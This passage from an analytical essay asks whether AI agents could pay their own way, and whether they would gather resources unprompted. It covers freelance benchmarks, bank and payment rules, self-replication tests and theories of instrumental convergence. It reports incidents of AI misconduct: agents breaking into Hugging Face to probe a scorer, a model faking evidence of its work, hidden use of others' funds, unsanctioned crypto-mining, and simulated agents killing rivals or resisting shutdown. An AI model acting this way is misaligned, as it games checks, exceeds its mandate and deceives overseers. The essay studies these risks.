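Inference prices are falling. OpenAI cut its token prices by 20% when it replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A cut of that size would lower the trial's inference cost from $133 a day to $107. The cost of a finished task can fall faster than the price of a token. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-6.2 Astra outperformed its predecessor on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. At a third of the cost, the agents in the trial would have needed $44 a day.

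Some models cost even less to run. Qu and colleagues cite one whose maker reports a cost of about a dollar an hour, or $24 a day. They also cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that reportedly published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, so the agent would have made a profit of about $5 a day if it cost a dollar an hour to run. One self-reported week is poor evidence of a lasting income, particularly when the money comes through a platform that can change its terms. Still, with running costs this low, an agent might not need much luck to break even for a while.

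### The share of paid work done acceptably

The revenue of an agent that sells its labour depends on how often clients accept its work. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* measures something close to this, using 240 projects that freelancers had completed on Upwork, including animations, floor plans, audio editing and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

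When the index appeared in 2025, the best agent had 2.5% of its projects accepted. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives July 2026 results of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation. The Chinese outlet 新智元 noted in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that the score would still have been 14.6% if the model had failed the other 22.

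Better models account for only part of the improvement. The newer agents also had larger budgets, up to 24 hours per project, more than thirty professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out.

An agent pays for its failures as well as its successes. If clients accept a share *q* of its projects at a price *p*, and each attempt costs *c*, the agent covers its costs only if *qp* ≥ *c*, or *p* ≥ *c*/*q*. The median project in the index was worth $200, and the mean was $632.60 because a few projects were much more expensive. The table applies both values to the published acceptance rates and budget caps.

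| Agent | Projects accepted | Income per attempt at $200 | Income per attempt at $632.60 | Budget cap per project | Price needed to cover the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent of 2025 | 2.5% | $5 | $16 | $30 | $1,200 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $13 | $40 | $50 | $800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $17 | $53 | $50 | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $32 | $100 | $150 | $950 |

Fable 5's acceptance rate is more than six times the best rate of 2025, but its spending cap is five times as high, so the break-even price per accepted project has fallen only from $1,200 to about $950. Opus 4.8 has half Fable 5's acceptance rate but comes closer to covering its costs. The caps overstate typical spending because the Center for AI Safety set them high enough for most projects to finish before reaching them. If Fable 5's average project cost a third of its cap, it would break even at $316 per accepted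 project, which is between the median price and the mean.

Using the mean price assumes that agents succeed as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. This assumption has some support, because the agents' success rate didn't fall on projects that took people longer. Scale Labs' "dollars earned" measure, the total value of the projects an agent completes acceptably, avoids the assumption and is better where an evaluator has it.

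The agent must also cover the costs of staying in business and finding work, which accounted for most of the $133 a day spent in the Bottleneck Labs trial. With *n* projects a day and overheads of *F*, the condition becomes *n*(*qp* − *c*) ≥ *F*. If everything cost a third as much, *F* would be $44 and *c* would be $50. At the mean price, Fable 5's acceptance rate would then leave about $50 per project, so the agent would need nearly one project a day. At $200, it would lose $18 on each project, and taking on more work would bankrupt it sooner. Clients would have to accept at least a quarter of its projects for it to cover project costs at that price.

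Averages also don't show the risk of a run of failures. An agent with a 15.8% chance of succeeding at each project has about an 18% chance of failing its first ten, which at Fable 5's cap could cost $1,500 before the first payment. Without a sponsor to cover that cost, the agent would have to hold that much in reserve.

### What the index leaves out

The agents in the index received complete briefs and didn't have to find clients. The index also excluded work that needs direct contact with clients or long-term evaluation. The seven agents of Bottleneck Labs had to find their own customers and got no orders, so *n* in the condition above was zero, and a better acceptance rate or a lower price per token would not have changed the result.

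In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the tasks in the index are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't show that an agent could do a whole job. Epoch AI has since given models less tidy tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the grading criteria on average. A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two newest, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Clients might accept less than Epoch does, but few pay a proportional share of the price for incomplete work.

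Agents are also bad at telling when their work is good enough to send. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model, which a judge could catch only by opening the model. An agent with no human to check its work would have the same difficulty, and refunds and departing customers would reduce its revenue.

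### Identity checks and bank accounts

An agent that earned enough would still need to hold the money. Before opening an account, US banks must collect and check a customer's name, address and identification number, plus a date of birth if the customer is an individual. Software has none of these in its own right, so any bank account that an agent uses belongs to a person or company. Bottleneck Labs provided the seven agents' current accounts.

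Banks are also restricting agents' use of other people's accounts. In October 2026, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that large US banks were detecting outside agents inside customers' accounts. Usually the customer had handed over a username and password, which breaks most banks' rule that humans must log in themselves. Morgan Stanley began blocking such agents, while JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi restricted them. Citi allows no outside agent to log in or make transactions, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. Bank of America's chief executive told CNBC that the bank is working with AI companies to ensure that a human authorises any money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

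Mills told CBS News that the agents were largely following their users' instructions without the bank's permission, and weren't hacking or emptying accounts (CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*). There were exceptions, such as an agent that phoned a bank to complain before consulting the account holder. No report has confirmed that a customer lost money. Charles Schwab's chief executive, who receives a daily count of blocked attempts, called the numbers fairly small.

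The banks are therefore mainly dealing with case 2, and occasionally with case 3. Their response still matters for case 4 because most of them have approved or are moving towards read-only access, which lets an agent see a balance but not commit any of the money.

How well they can enforce this is less clear. A banking source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block agents that use customers' credentials, while Mills's sources said that many banks can't tell whether a user directed an agent's actions. Both accounts may be accurate, since it is easier to detect that software is operating an account than to find out who told it to. A rule that a human must approve each payment works even when the bank can't read the agent's instructions.

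### Contracts and company law

Money is of limited use to an agent that can't make a binding agreement. The US E-Sign Act of 2000 allows an "electronic agent" to take part in forming a contract if its action is legally attributable to the person the contract binds. This suits case 2 well, where Andon Labs, for example, is the legal employer of the workers Luna hired. In case 4 there may be no such person, and a landlord or cloud company would have nobody to sue for unpaid rent.

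A company can own property and sign contracts, but it also needs people. Delaware, where many US companies register, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, and UK law requires at least one director to be. An AI agent may do all the work of such a company without legally becoming its owner or director.

Courts have so far looked for humans to hold responsible for what software does. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability lawsuit over a teenager's suicide to proceed against a chatbot's developers. Qu and colleagues worry that this approach will become harder to apply as an agent changes its strategies and copies itself, because its conduct may have little to do with what its developer designed.

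Qu and colleagues consider giving such agents a limited legal personality, roughly like a company's. A court could then fine the agent, order it to stop, or require it to carry insurance or post a bond. Claimants would also have something to claim against. But developers might use the agent as a shield, so Qu and colleagues want courts to be able to freeze or seize its funds, and want the people who enabled or profited from it to remain liable. The cost of insurance and bonds would also make it harder for the agent to break even.

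### What payment systems for agents authorise

Several companies have built ways for agents to pay. They differ in how much a payment reveals about the human behind it.

Google's AP2 requires every purchase to be backed by a user's signature. Its two modes correspond to cases 1 and 2. If an agent exceeds the signed limits, its payment should fail.

Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard's Agent Pay, both announced in 2025, also begin with a human customer, who verifies their identity and sets conditions such as a spending limit. The agent then spends the customer's money or credit, using a digital token issued for it in place of the card number. The bank that issued the card can decline a payment.

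x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, is built for small payments between programs. It takes its name from 402, the web's long-unused code for "payment required". A program asks a server for some data, the server replies with a price, and the program sends a signed payment, usually in a digital currency pegged to the dollar. The server checks that the payment is valid and delivers the data. Nothing in this exchange requires evidence that a human approved the purchase. If there is a mandate, it lies outside the protocol, in the decision to fund the wallet and in whatever limits its software imposes.

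Qu and colleagues cite AP2 and x402 as examples of how machines could make payments without human involvement. That describes x402 reasonably well, but AP2 still involves a human, just at an earlier point. A successful payment through any of these systems shows that an agent could commit money. To find out whose money it was, an evaluator has to check who funded the account and who can still withdraw the money.

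The second is important for cryptocurrency wallets, where whoever has the cryptographic key has control and no bank has to verify an identity. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for an agent that produces copies of itself. Each copy may have its own wallet, all may share one with the developer, or each may keep a private wallet and pass its surplus to the developer as a kind of tax. They expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. With a shared wallet, the developer can stop the agents by withdrawing the money, so the agents still have a sponsor and do not meet case 4.

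### Tests of obtaining resources and self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured some of the abilities an agent would need to keep running without its sponsor. Its RepliBench benchmark (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) has 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover obtaining resources, acquiring a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), starting that copy on other computers, and keeping it running there.

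Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that ran Anthropic's first office shop at a loss, did best of the five models tested. It had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine when given the hardest version of each. The models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread copies of themselves in test environments, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting deployments. Black and colleagues concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

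Success at least once in ten attempts is a generous standard, since a model that succeeds on only 6.7% of single attempts has an even chance of meeting it. The standard is useful for detecting an ability early, but it is a poor measure of whether an agent could rely on that ability, because a test lets the model start again after a failure, while a bank or cloud company might close its account.

Success on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% for the leading models of 2023 to about 60% for those of 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The institute didn't think models could yet complete the whole series of steps in the real world undetected. A good average is not enough for that, because an agent has to get through every stage. If it had a 60% chance at each of four stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time.

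These results are old for this field, and today's models would presumably score higher. A more lasting limitation is that the tests run in controlled, simplified environments and mostly examine one step at a time. They also don't measure profit. An agent that can obtain computing power once may be unable to pay for it the next month, and each copy it starts adds to the bill. Ten copies of an agent that loses $133 a day would together lose $1,330 a day.

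### Whether self-funding is too hard

Sceptics doubt that an agent could earn more than it costs to run. Qu and colleagues accept this as a fair description of the near term and name several obstacles, including errors that build up over long tasks and the lack of tests that count revenue and costs together. They reply that an agent could still make a profit by specialising or by working only in good periods, and that falling costs will widen the range of profitable work.

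An agent might do better by specialising. The early successes in the Remote Labor Index clustered in a few kinds of work, such as audio editing, logos and report writing, so an average over all 240 projects understates what a specialist could do. An agent that took only $200 jobs, had half of them accepted and spent $50 on each attempt would make an average of $50 per attempt before overheads. But it would need to know in advance which jobs suited it, and agents tend to misjudge their own work. Prices should also fall first for the easy jobs. A client who can get an acceptable logo from their own AI subscription has little reason to pay $200 for one, and other agents could offer the same logo for less.

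Falling costs help the agent, but they also help its competitors and the clients who might otherwise have hired it. If prices for the work fall as fast as token prices, the agent is no closer to breaking even.

Working intermittently is more plausible, since an agent with savings can pause at little cost until conditions improve. It would first need a profitable period to build up those savings.

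The objection still holds for now, but for a different reason. In 2025 the reason was that agents did almost no freelance work to a professional standard. Now that their acceptance rate is 15.8% and costs are falling, the bigger obstacle seems to be getting the work at all. The only evidence here on that is seven three-day attempts. An evaluator could learn more without releasing anything by recording the costs of a sponsored agent's model, computer, fees and staff time spent on repairs, then checking over several months whether its customers' payments would have covered them.

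The condition assumes that the agent pays for what it uses. A program that ran on stolen computing power could keep running without earning anything, as botnets do, so showing that honest self-funding is too hard would not rule out every system without a sponsor. Qu and colleagues make the related point that an agent that adjusts its methods to maximise revenue may drift into illegal work if that pays better, even when its developer did not intend this.

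### Whether providers can cut agents off

The other objection is that cloud companies, platforms and governments will block such agents. Qu and colleagues agree that central control creates barriers, but argue that no single authority covers every provider and country, and that an agent with its own wallet depends less on any one institution. They think control would make such agents less common but would not prevent them from existing.

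That is probably right as a claim about what is possible. But it is a large concession, because the harm these agents could do depends partly on how common they become. Qu and colleagues respond that rare agents could still be harmful, and cite early malware as a precedent. But early malware spread on machines that other people paid for, so its growth was much less limited than that of an agent that has to pay for every machine it runs on.

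Companies can quickly restrict an agent's access to their services, even when it can pay. In the Bottleneck Labs trial, two email providers restricted the Qwen agent within three days, while it still had money in the bank. An agent that runs on Claude or GPT would likewise stop working if Anthropic or OpenAI closed its account. If an agent runs on an open model, whose weights anyone can download, no model provider can switch it off, but the owner of the computer it runs on still could.

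Cut-offs and break-even also affect each other. Qu and colleagues state the condition for a line of copies to survive as

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown),

where the first term is the rate at which working copies appear and the second is the rate at which others shut them down. Suppose providers close the average copy after eight days. If a copy needs ten days to earn the cost of a successor on top of its own running costs, the line dies out, even though each copy makes a profit. Providers therefore don't have to find every agent at once. They only have to close accounts faster than the agents can earn replacements, and an agent that barely breaks even has nothing left over to pay for one.

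## Judging whether a system would act without being told to

An agent that could earn enough to cover its costs might never try to. The shop agent may have the skill to open a second shop and still leave its $500 alone until the owner says otherwise, just as most people who could run a business don't. Whether it would commit resources unasked depends on its goals, though according to an argument older than today's language models, almost any goals would lead it to do so.

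### Why almost any goal makes resources useful

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still behave harmfully. He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. For example, a system that always does whatever it predicts will lead to the most paperclips has a reason to keep running, since stopping would mean fewer paperclips. It also has a reason to gather energy, metal and money, although nobody programmed it to seek them.

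The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in 2012. An instrumental goal, such as getting money, is one that an agent pursues because it helps to achieve another goal. In his thesis of instrumental convergence, Bostrom argued that a few such goals would help "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will pursue them. The five he listed are preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, improving technology, and acquiring resources. He combined this with the claim that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very intelligent system could have almost any goal.

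The word "therefore" carries much of the weight, as Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out. He separates three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** some things would improve an agent's chances of success, for a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

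Thorstad focuses on the last of these because arguments about existential risk depend on it. To commit resources without a command, an agent only has to pursue resources beyond the limits of its mandate, and spending $300 on the owner's card would be enough. So an objection that defeats the catastrophic claim may not defeat the smaller one.

### Benson-Tilsen and Soares: taking resources from places the agent doesn't care about

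The model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) is the closest this literature comes to a theory of resource allocation. Its universe consists of separate regions, each of which is in some state at every step.

1. The agent divides its pool of resources among the regions, and may hold some back.
2. In each region it picks an action from those that the resources there make possible. Some action is always possible, even with no resources.
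3. Each region moves to a new state, which depends only on its old state and on the action taken there.
4. The actions use up, preserve or produce resources, and whatever results goes back into the pool.

When the agent stops, it adds up how much it values the final state of each region:

*U*(*s*) = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ)

The agent follows whichever feasible plan makes this total largest. It is indifferent to a region if every state of that region is worth the same to it. The theorems describe when the agent will interfere with such a region despite its indifference.

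Benson-Tilsen and Soares rely on what they call a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that may need some resources to start but does not use them up permanently, and that produces new resources along the way. Their example is building solar panels, which eventually return the energy used to make them.

Suppose one region is the mug shop and another is a neighbour's storeroom, which the agent doesn't care about. The agent can bring the shop to a value of 100 with its own resources, or 130 if it adds shelves from the storeroom, and fetching them is a cheap lunch. One theorem implies that every optimal plan then takes something from the storeroom, because a plan that leaves it alone can reach at most 100.

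A further theorem covers an agent that cares about the storeroom a little. Let Δ be the difference in value between the storeroom's best and worst states. The agent still takes from it if

130 > 100 + Δ.

The agent takes the shelves when Δ = 20, but the theorem no longer applies when Δ = 40, and the agent may leave them.

The "Bit Universe" is a toy example that illustrates this result. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which ruins it and yields a unit of energy, or spend a unit to switch a bit from 0 to 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with some regions counting for more than others. If 1s in a region don't count toward that goal, and there are enough 0s elsewhere to work on, the agent burns all or all but one of the region's bits. If they do count, it still changes the region, setting some bits to 1 and burning nearly all the rest.

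The mathematics is simple, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares say themselves, so the assumptions matter more. They assume that the agent finds the best plan without error, which in practice would require near-omniscience. They also assume that the agent stands outside the world it acts on, that it values each region of that world separately, and that only the final state counts. Extra resources can never hurt the agent, because they only add to what it can do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that the model does not predict when an agent of limited ability would start behaving this way.

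The assumption that matters most for the shop is that nothing in the model corresponds to a mandate. Ownership and permission can affect the agent only through *U*, as part of Δ. If an agent strongly disvalues spending money nobody gave it, Δ is large for the owner's card, and the theorem does not imply anything about whether it will use the card. This is Omohundro's "unless explicitly counteracted" in mathematical form. The model shows that an agent with no scruples about a resource will take it when it helps, but not how strong the scruples of real systems are.

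### Turner and colleagues: keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a model with states of the world and moves between them, but no resources. Each state gives the agent a reward, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing moves that earns the highest total discounted reward.

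They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to do well from there, over all the rewards that it might turn out to have:

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\* is the highest total reward the agent can earn starting from state *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for already being in *s*, because the agent can no longer affect it. E averages over possible reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

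The theorems compare states by counting. Suppose the shop agent can shut down, which leads to a single final state, or carry on and then settle in one of three others. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of these, and one of the other three states gets it in 18. So even when no one has specified the agent's goal, carrying on is optimal for three quarters of the assignments, ignoring small effects of timing.

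The general version does not require specific reward values. If the futures open from one state include a relabelled copy of those open from another, then for any reward function, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards give the first state more power than the second as give it less. A second theorem establishes the same pattern for which move tends to be optimal. Shutdown is the extreme case because a system in that state can only stay there. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) illustrates this with video games, where a player has to avoid dying whether the goal is to finish the game or just to see new parts of it.

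Turner and colleagues discuss resources only at the end, where they conjecture, without proof, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. The theorem about moves also requires that no third move lead to the same futures, and that condition often fails in a shop. For example, an agent that can order stock today or wait and order it tomorrow has such a third move.

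A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing some setting, such as its goal, redirects it towards different outcomes. The result covers any procedure that chooses by the expected utility of outcomes. This partly answers the objection that no real system is optimal, but the argument still relies on counting possible goals, and most objections are to that counting.

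### From useful to pursued

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts that resources would be useful to many agents but denies that much follows from this. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he won't try to become one, because the attempt would take time that he values more and would probably fail. Thorstad makes a similar point about robbing a bank. Both are right that an argument about what an agent will do has to include what the agent would give up to get the resource, the chance of failure, and whatever else the agent cares about. For example, an agent that only wants to bring its owner a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and accumulate money on the way.

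Some people reply that acquiring resources would have few downsides for a very capable system. Gallow answers that a downside is just something an agent doesn't want, so this reply is a claim about the agent's desires, and the argument was supposed to work without assumptions about desires. That seems correct for a hypothetical superintelligence with unknown desires, but it is less persuasive for an AI agent working in a shop. Much of what deters a person from robbing a bank, such as prison, doesn't apply to software that has someone else's card number in its files. Unless training has given the agent some aversion to using the card, doing so may have almost no downside for it.

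Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, shows how the possible gains and losses from seeking power can trade off. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of reaching its goal now and would have a 90% chance with more money, but the attempt to get the money fails with probability *p*, and failure leaves no chance of reaching the goal. The agent should make the attempt if 0.9(1 − *p*) > 0.6, that is, if *p* is below one third. So an agent that cares only about its goal may accept a serious risk of being caught. The dispute here is about whether the gain to the assigned goal exceeds everything the agent would lose or mind losing.

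### What random goals would favour

Gallow's second objection goes deeper. He grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what it would be likely to do. He represents the desires by giving each way the world might turn out a number for how much the agent wants it. He assumes that the draw favours no outcome over any other, that each number is as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it, and that how much the agent wants one outcome is independent of how much it wants any other.

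Under these conditions, an agent choosing between two actions with different expected consequences is equally likely to prefer either one. For example, it is as likely to prefer leaving money as taking it. With only two options, therefore, random desires do not bias the agent towards acquiring resources.

With three or more options, some biases appear. If desires follow a normal distribution, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. An action certain to bring about one outcome might be very good or very bad by the agent's standards, but an even gamble between two outcomes averages their values, so its spread of possible values is about 29% narrower. The action with the wider spread is more often the best of the three, and also more often the worst. Gallow finds two further biases, towards preserving present desires and towards having more choices later.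 He finds none towards resources, survival or self-improvement, and he thinks the biases he does find give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

Gallow's result differs from Turner's 18 out of 24 because the random desires are about different things. In earlier formal models, different actions can often lead to the same final state, and the agent doesn't care how it got there. Gallow's outcomes include the action itself, so "forty mugs, bought with the owner's money" and "forty mugs, bought with the shop's money" are different outcomes, and a random agent may prefer either. As Gallow says, real choices do differ in this way. But suppose an agent's desires had one part about the stock on the shelves and another about the means of paying. If the second part were equally likely to favor either means, the usefulness of extra money would still make the agent slightly more likely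 to seek it. Tarsney similarly suggests that, for all we know, an agent is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it.

Tarsney defines power as the range of gambles over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If position A offers everything that position B does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose A, since B is never better and for some goals is worse. If A extends the range in every direction, almost any agent will choose it. Money, energy and computing power come close to extending the range this way when they come with no conditions attached, because they improve the agent's chances at whatever it attempts.

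Extra resources usually come with drawbacks. The extra $300 lets the agent buy stock but also creates a fair chance that the owner will notice and shut the agent down. Neither position then includes all the options of the other, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict choices for all random goals. A version of his example with four possible outcomes shows why. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome's probability to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the rest.

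| Agent | Value of ruling one outcome out | Value of favouring one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Content with any outcome except one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Content with only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Which option gives more power depends on the agent. Tarsney concludes that the argument is most predictive for agents with a good chance at absolute or nearly absolute power, which would let them choose almost any outcome. It is least predictive in a crowded world where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. An AI agent with a few hundred dollars and a bank that distrusts it is in the second position, so the mathematics is less useful for predicting the behavior of existing agents than of the ones that worry people most.

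*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the possibility of a human override as a disadvantage to an agent. It derives this from premises about the agent's persistence rather than from a probability distribution over goals. This avoids one part of Gallow's objection, but the argument applies to real systems only if they satisfy those premises. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's reasoning first needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

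### Whether trained goals resemble random ones

Thorstad objects to Turner's theorems because nobody picks an agent's values at random. An agent whose values favour shutting itself down will act on those values, even if most reshufflings of them would favour staying on. The reshufflings are worrying only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad gives the example of a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but we can't tell what that person is likely to do by counting them.

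Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent can move about forever but which it can never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. So either the danger has an easy fix, or a sensible agent would see that all these states are equivalent, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour. The second answer seems more plausible, and it weakens the argument from counting. It doesn't affect Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem, which involves no counting and applies to each set of values separately, provided that the resource helps enough and the agent has little enough objection to taking it.

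Thorstad's remaining objection is that Turner and colleagues show that an agent would avoid being shut down, not that it would set out to disempower people. Tarsney concedes much of this. He defends only the thesis that power is useful to most agents, and says he has given no reason to think that real agents' goals will be anything like random.

The usual reason for expecting a system to act without being told to is that training goes wrong in known ways. Developers reward something that only approximates what they want, or a system learns a goal that fitted its training but doesn't fit the world. Thorstad gives examples of both. One program, rewarded for leaving few tomatoes visibly dry, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another, trained to open chests with keys, also learned to treat collecting keys as a goal, so where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored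 the chests. The second program is a very small example of the behaviour at issue here, because it acquired a resource for its own sake after training in which the resource had only been a means.

Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that a language model understands enough to avoid such mistakes. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons. This is the weakest step in an otherwise careful paper, because the AllocBench experiments showed that a model's answers in an interview are poor evidence of how it will act. Thorstad is still right, more broadly, that a model that understands what people want is less likely to learn an absurd goal by accident, and that no known training failure comes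 close to the scale that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires.

The counting argument suits language models better than Thorstad allows in one respect, because people retarget these systems constantly. The same model gets thousands of different goals a day from its users. If a bit more money or computing power would help with most of them, the pull toward acquiring resources that Omohundro described will recur across those tasks, even if the model has no lasting desires. Whatever respect for limits the model learned in training restrains that pull, and we can learn how strong that restraint is only by observing agents, not from a theorem.

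### Waste, overreach and acquisition

Three kinds of behaviour look alike on a bank statement.

- **Waste:** the agent spends without any plan that the spending serves. A shop agent caught in a loop might order the same forty mugs six times.
- **Overreach:** the agent exceeds its limits to accomplish the task it was given, for instance by charging stock to the owner's personal card because the sales target requires it.
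- **Acquisition for an unassigned end:** the agent gathers or keeps resources for a purpose that neither the task nor the owner supplied, such as moving a little of the takings each week to an account that the shop never uses.

A spending cap and better software would address waste. Overreach means the agent gives too little weight to its limits. Only the third possibility would show that a system has ends of its own, and headline writers tend to assume it.

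Some of the cases already described are easy to classify. The two managers of Anthropic's office shop wasted tokens when they chatted through the night about transcendence. The OpenAI research model overreached when it paid its fees with somebody else's test currency, because the fees were part of its coding task. Its silence about the source of the money doesn't change this classification, because an agent can conceal overreach as well as a private project.

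A far bigger incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cyber-security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, published that August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They had organised a large amount of labour without a command. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

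On that reading, the incident was overreach, because the agents sought information about the scorer for the sake of an evaluation that people had set them. But a score is only a stand-in for what the evaluators wanted, and an agent that breaks into a company to learn about its score has put the score well above that purpose. The incident also shows that overreach can be large and organised, so the absence of an independent goal does not make an agent's actions harmless.

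Alibaba's case is the hardest to classify. The team that trained ROME, an AI agent for software work, reported that during training the model used some of its assigned processors to mine cryptocurrency, though none of its tasks called for this. The team learned of the mining from security alerts on the training servers, which it matched to episodes in which the model was running code. The mining diverted computing power from training.

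The mining was certainly beyond the mandate, so it belongs in case 3. The team's account establishes that the model diverted computing power, but not that it had a purpose for the money that mining produces. Training of this kind rewards a model for results and lets it try many actions, and the internet text that models learn from contains plenty of mining software, so a model might start such a program as one more thing to do with a computer. If it never checked the proceeds or tried to use them, the episode was closer to waste that happened to produce money. If it kept the coins and later spent them, or returned to mining across unrelated tasks, that would be the strongest evidence so far of a system acquiring resources for an end nobody assigned.

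Single incidents also don't show how often a system acts without being told to. To estimate that, an evaluator has to record the uneventful runs too. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. They occurred in 10 of the runs, or 8.2%, so an agent that took one unsanctioned action often took another in the same run. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 14%. At 8.2%, ten similar runs would have a 57% chance of including at least one unsanctioned action.

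The 8.2% figure is high enough to matter to anyone who gives an agent a budget. "Unsanctioned" covers any step outside the limits, whatever the reason, so an agent that opens a forbidden file to finish its work counts the same as one that takes money. The figure therefore measures case 3 in the broad sense, under the conditions of those runs, and not the rate of independent goals or unauthorised spending.

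### Experiments on resource-seeking

Researchers can offer a model resources in a controlled experiment and observe what it does. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models into a simulated world where each agent uses energy and dies when it runs out. Agents could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or attack one another. Nobody told them to survive. When energy was plentiful, they often shared it. Under extreme scarcity, some models killed other agents for their energy, and the attack rate in the strongest models exceeded 80%.

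A second test in the same study bears more directly on commands. The researchers told agents to fetch a treasure. When the way there led through deadly poison, the share that complied fell from 100% to 33%, because most agents put survival ahead of the task.

These high rates appear to match Omohundro's prediction, but the setting resembles a survival game, and models have read many descriptions of how characters in such games behave. Turning back may also be partly a sensible way to complete the task, since an agent that dies before it reaches the treasure can't deliver it. The experiment shows that models readily adopt survival and gathering resources as aims when a situation suggests them, but it doesn't show whether they would do so while running a shop.

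*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) measured how much a prompt's wording affects behaviour such as avoiding shutdown or making copies of oneself. The study added a short passage to the end of each prompt in InstrumentalEval, a set of scenarios that test for such behaviour. Qwen3-30B, one of Alibaba's open models, showed the behaviour in 81.69% of cases when the passage encouraged it and in 2.82% when the passage discouraged it.

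A tendency that a sentence or two can almost remove fits Omohundro's description of a drive that is present unless something counteracts it, and doesn't look like a settled goal. Less reassuringly, a sentence or two could also bring the behaviour out, and an owner who tells an agent to make as much money as possible, whatever it takes, may be writing such a sentence. A task that goes on for weeks also differs from a scenario, because an agent that has discarded most of its early text, as the agents in the year-long simulations had to, may no longer have the discouraging sentence.

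### Telling overreach from an independent goal

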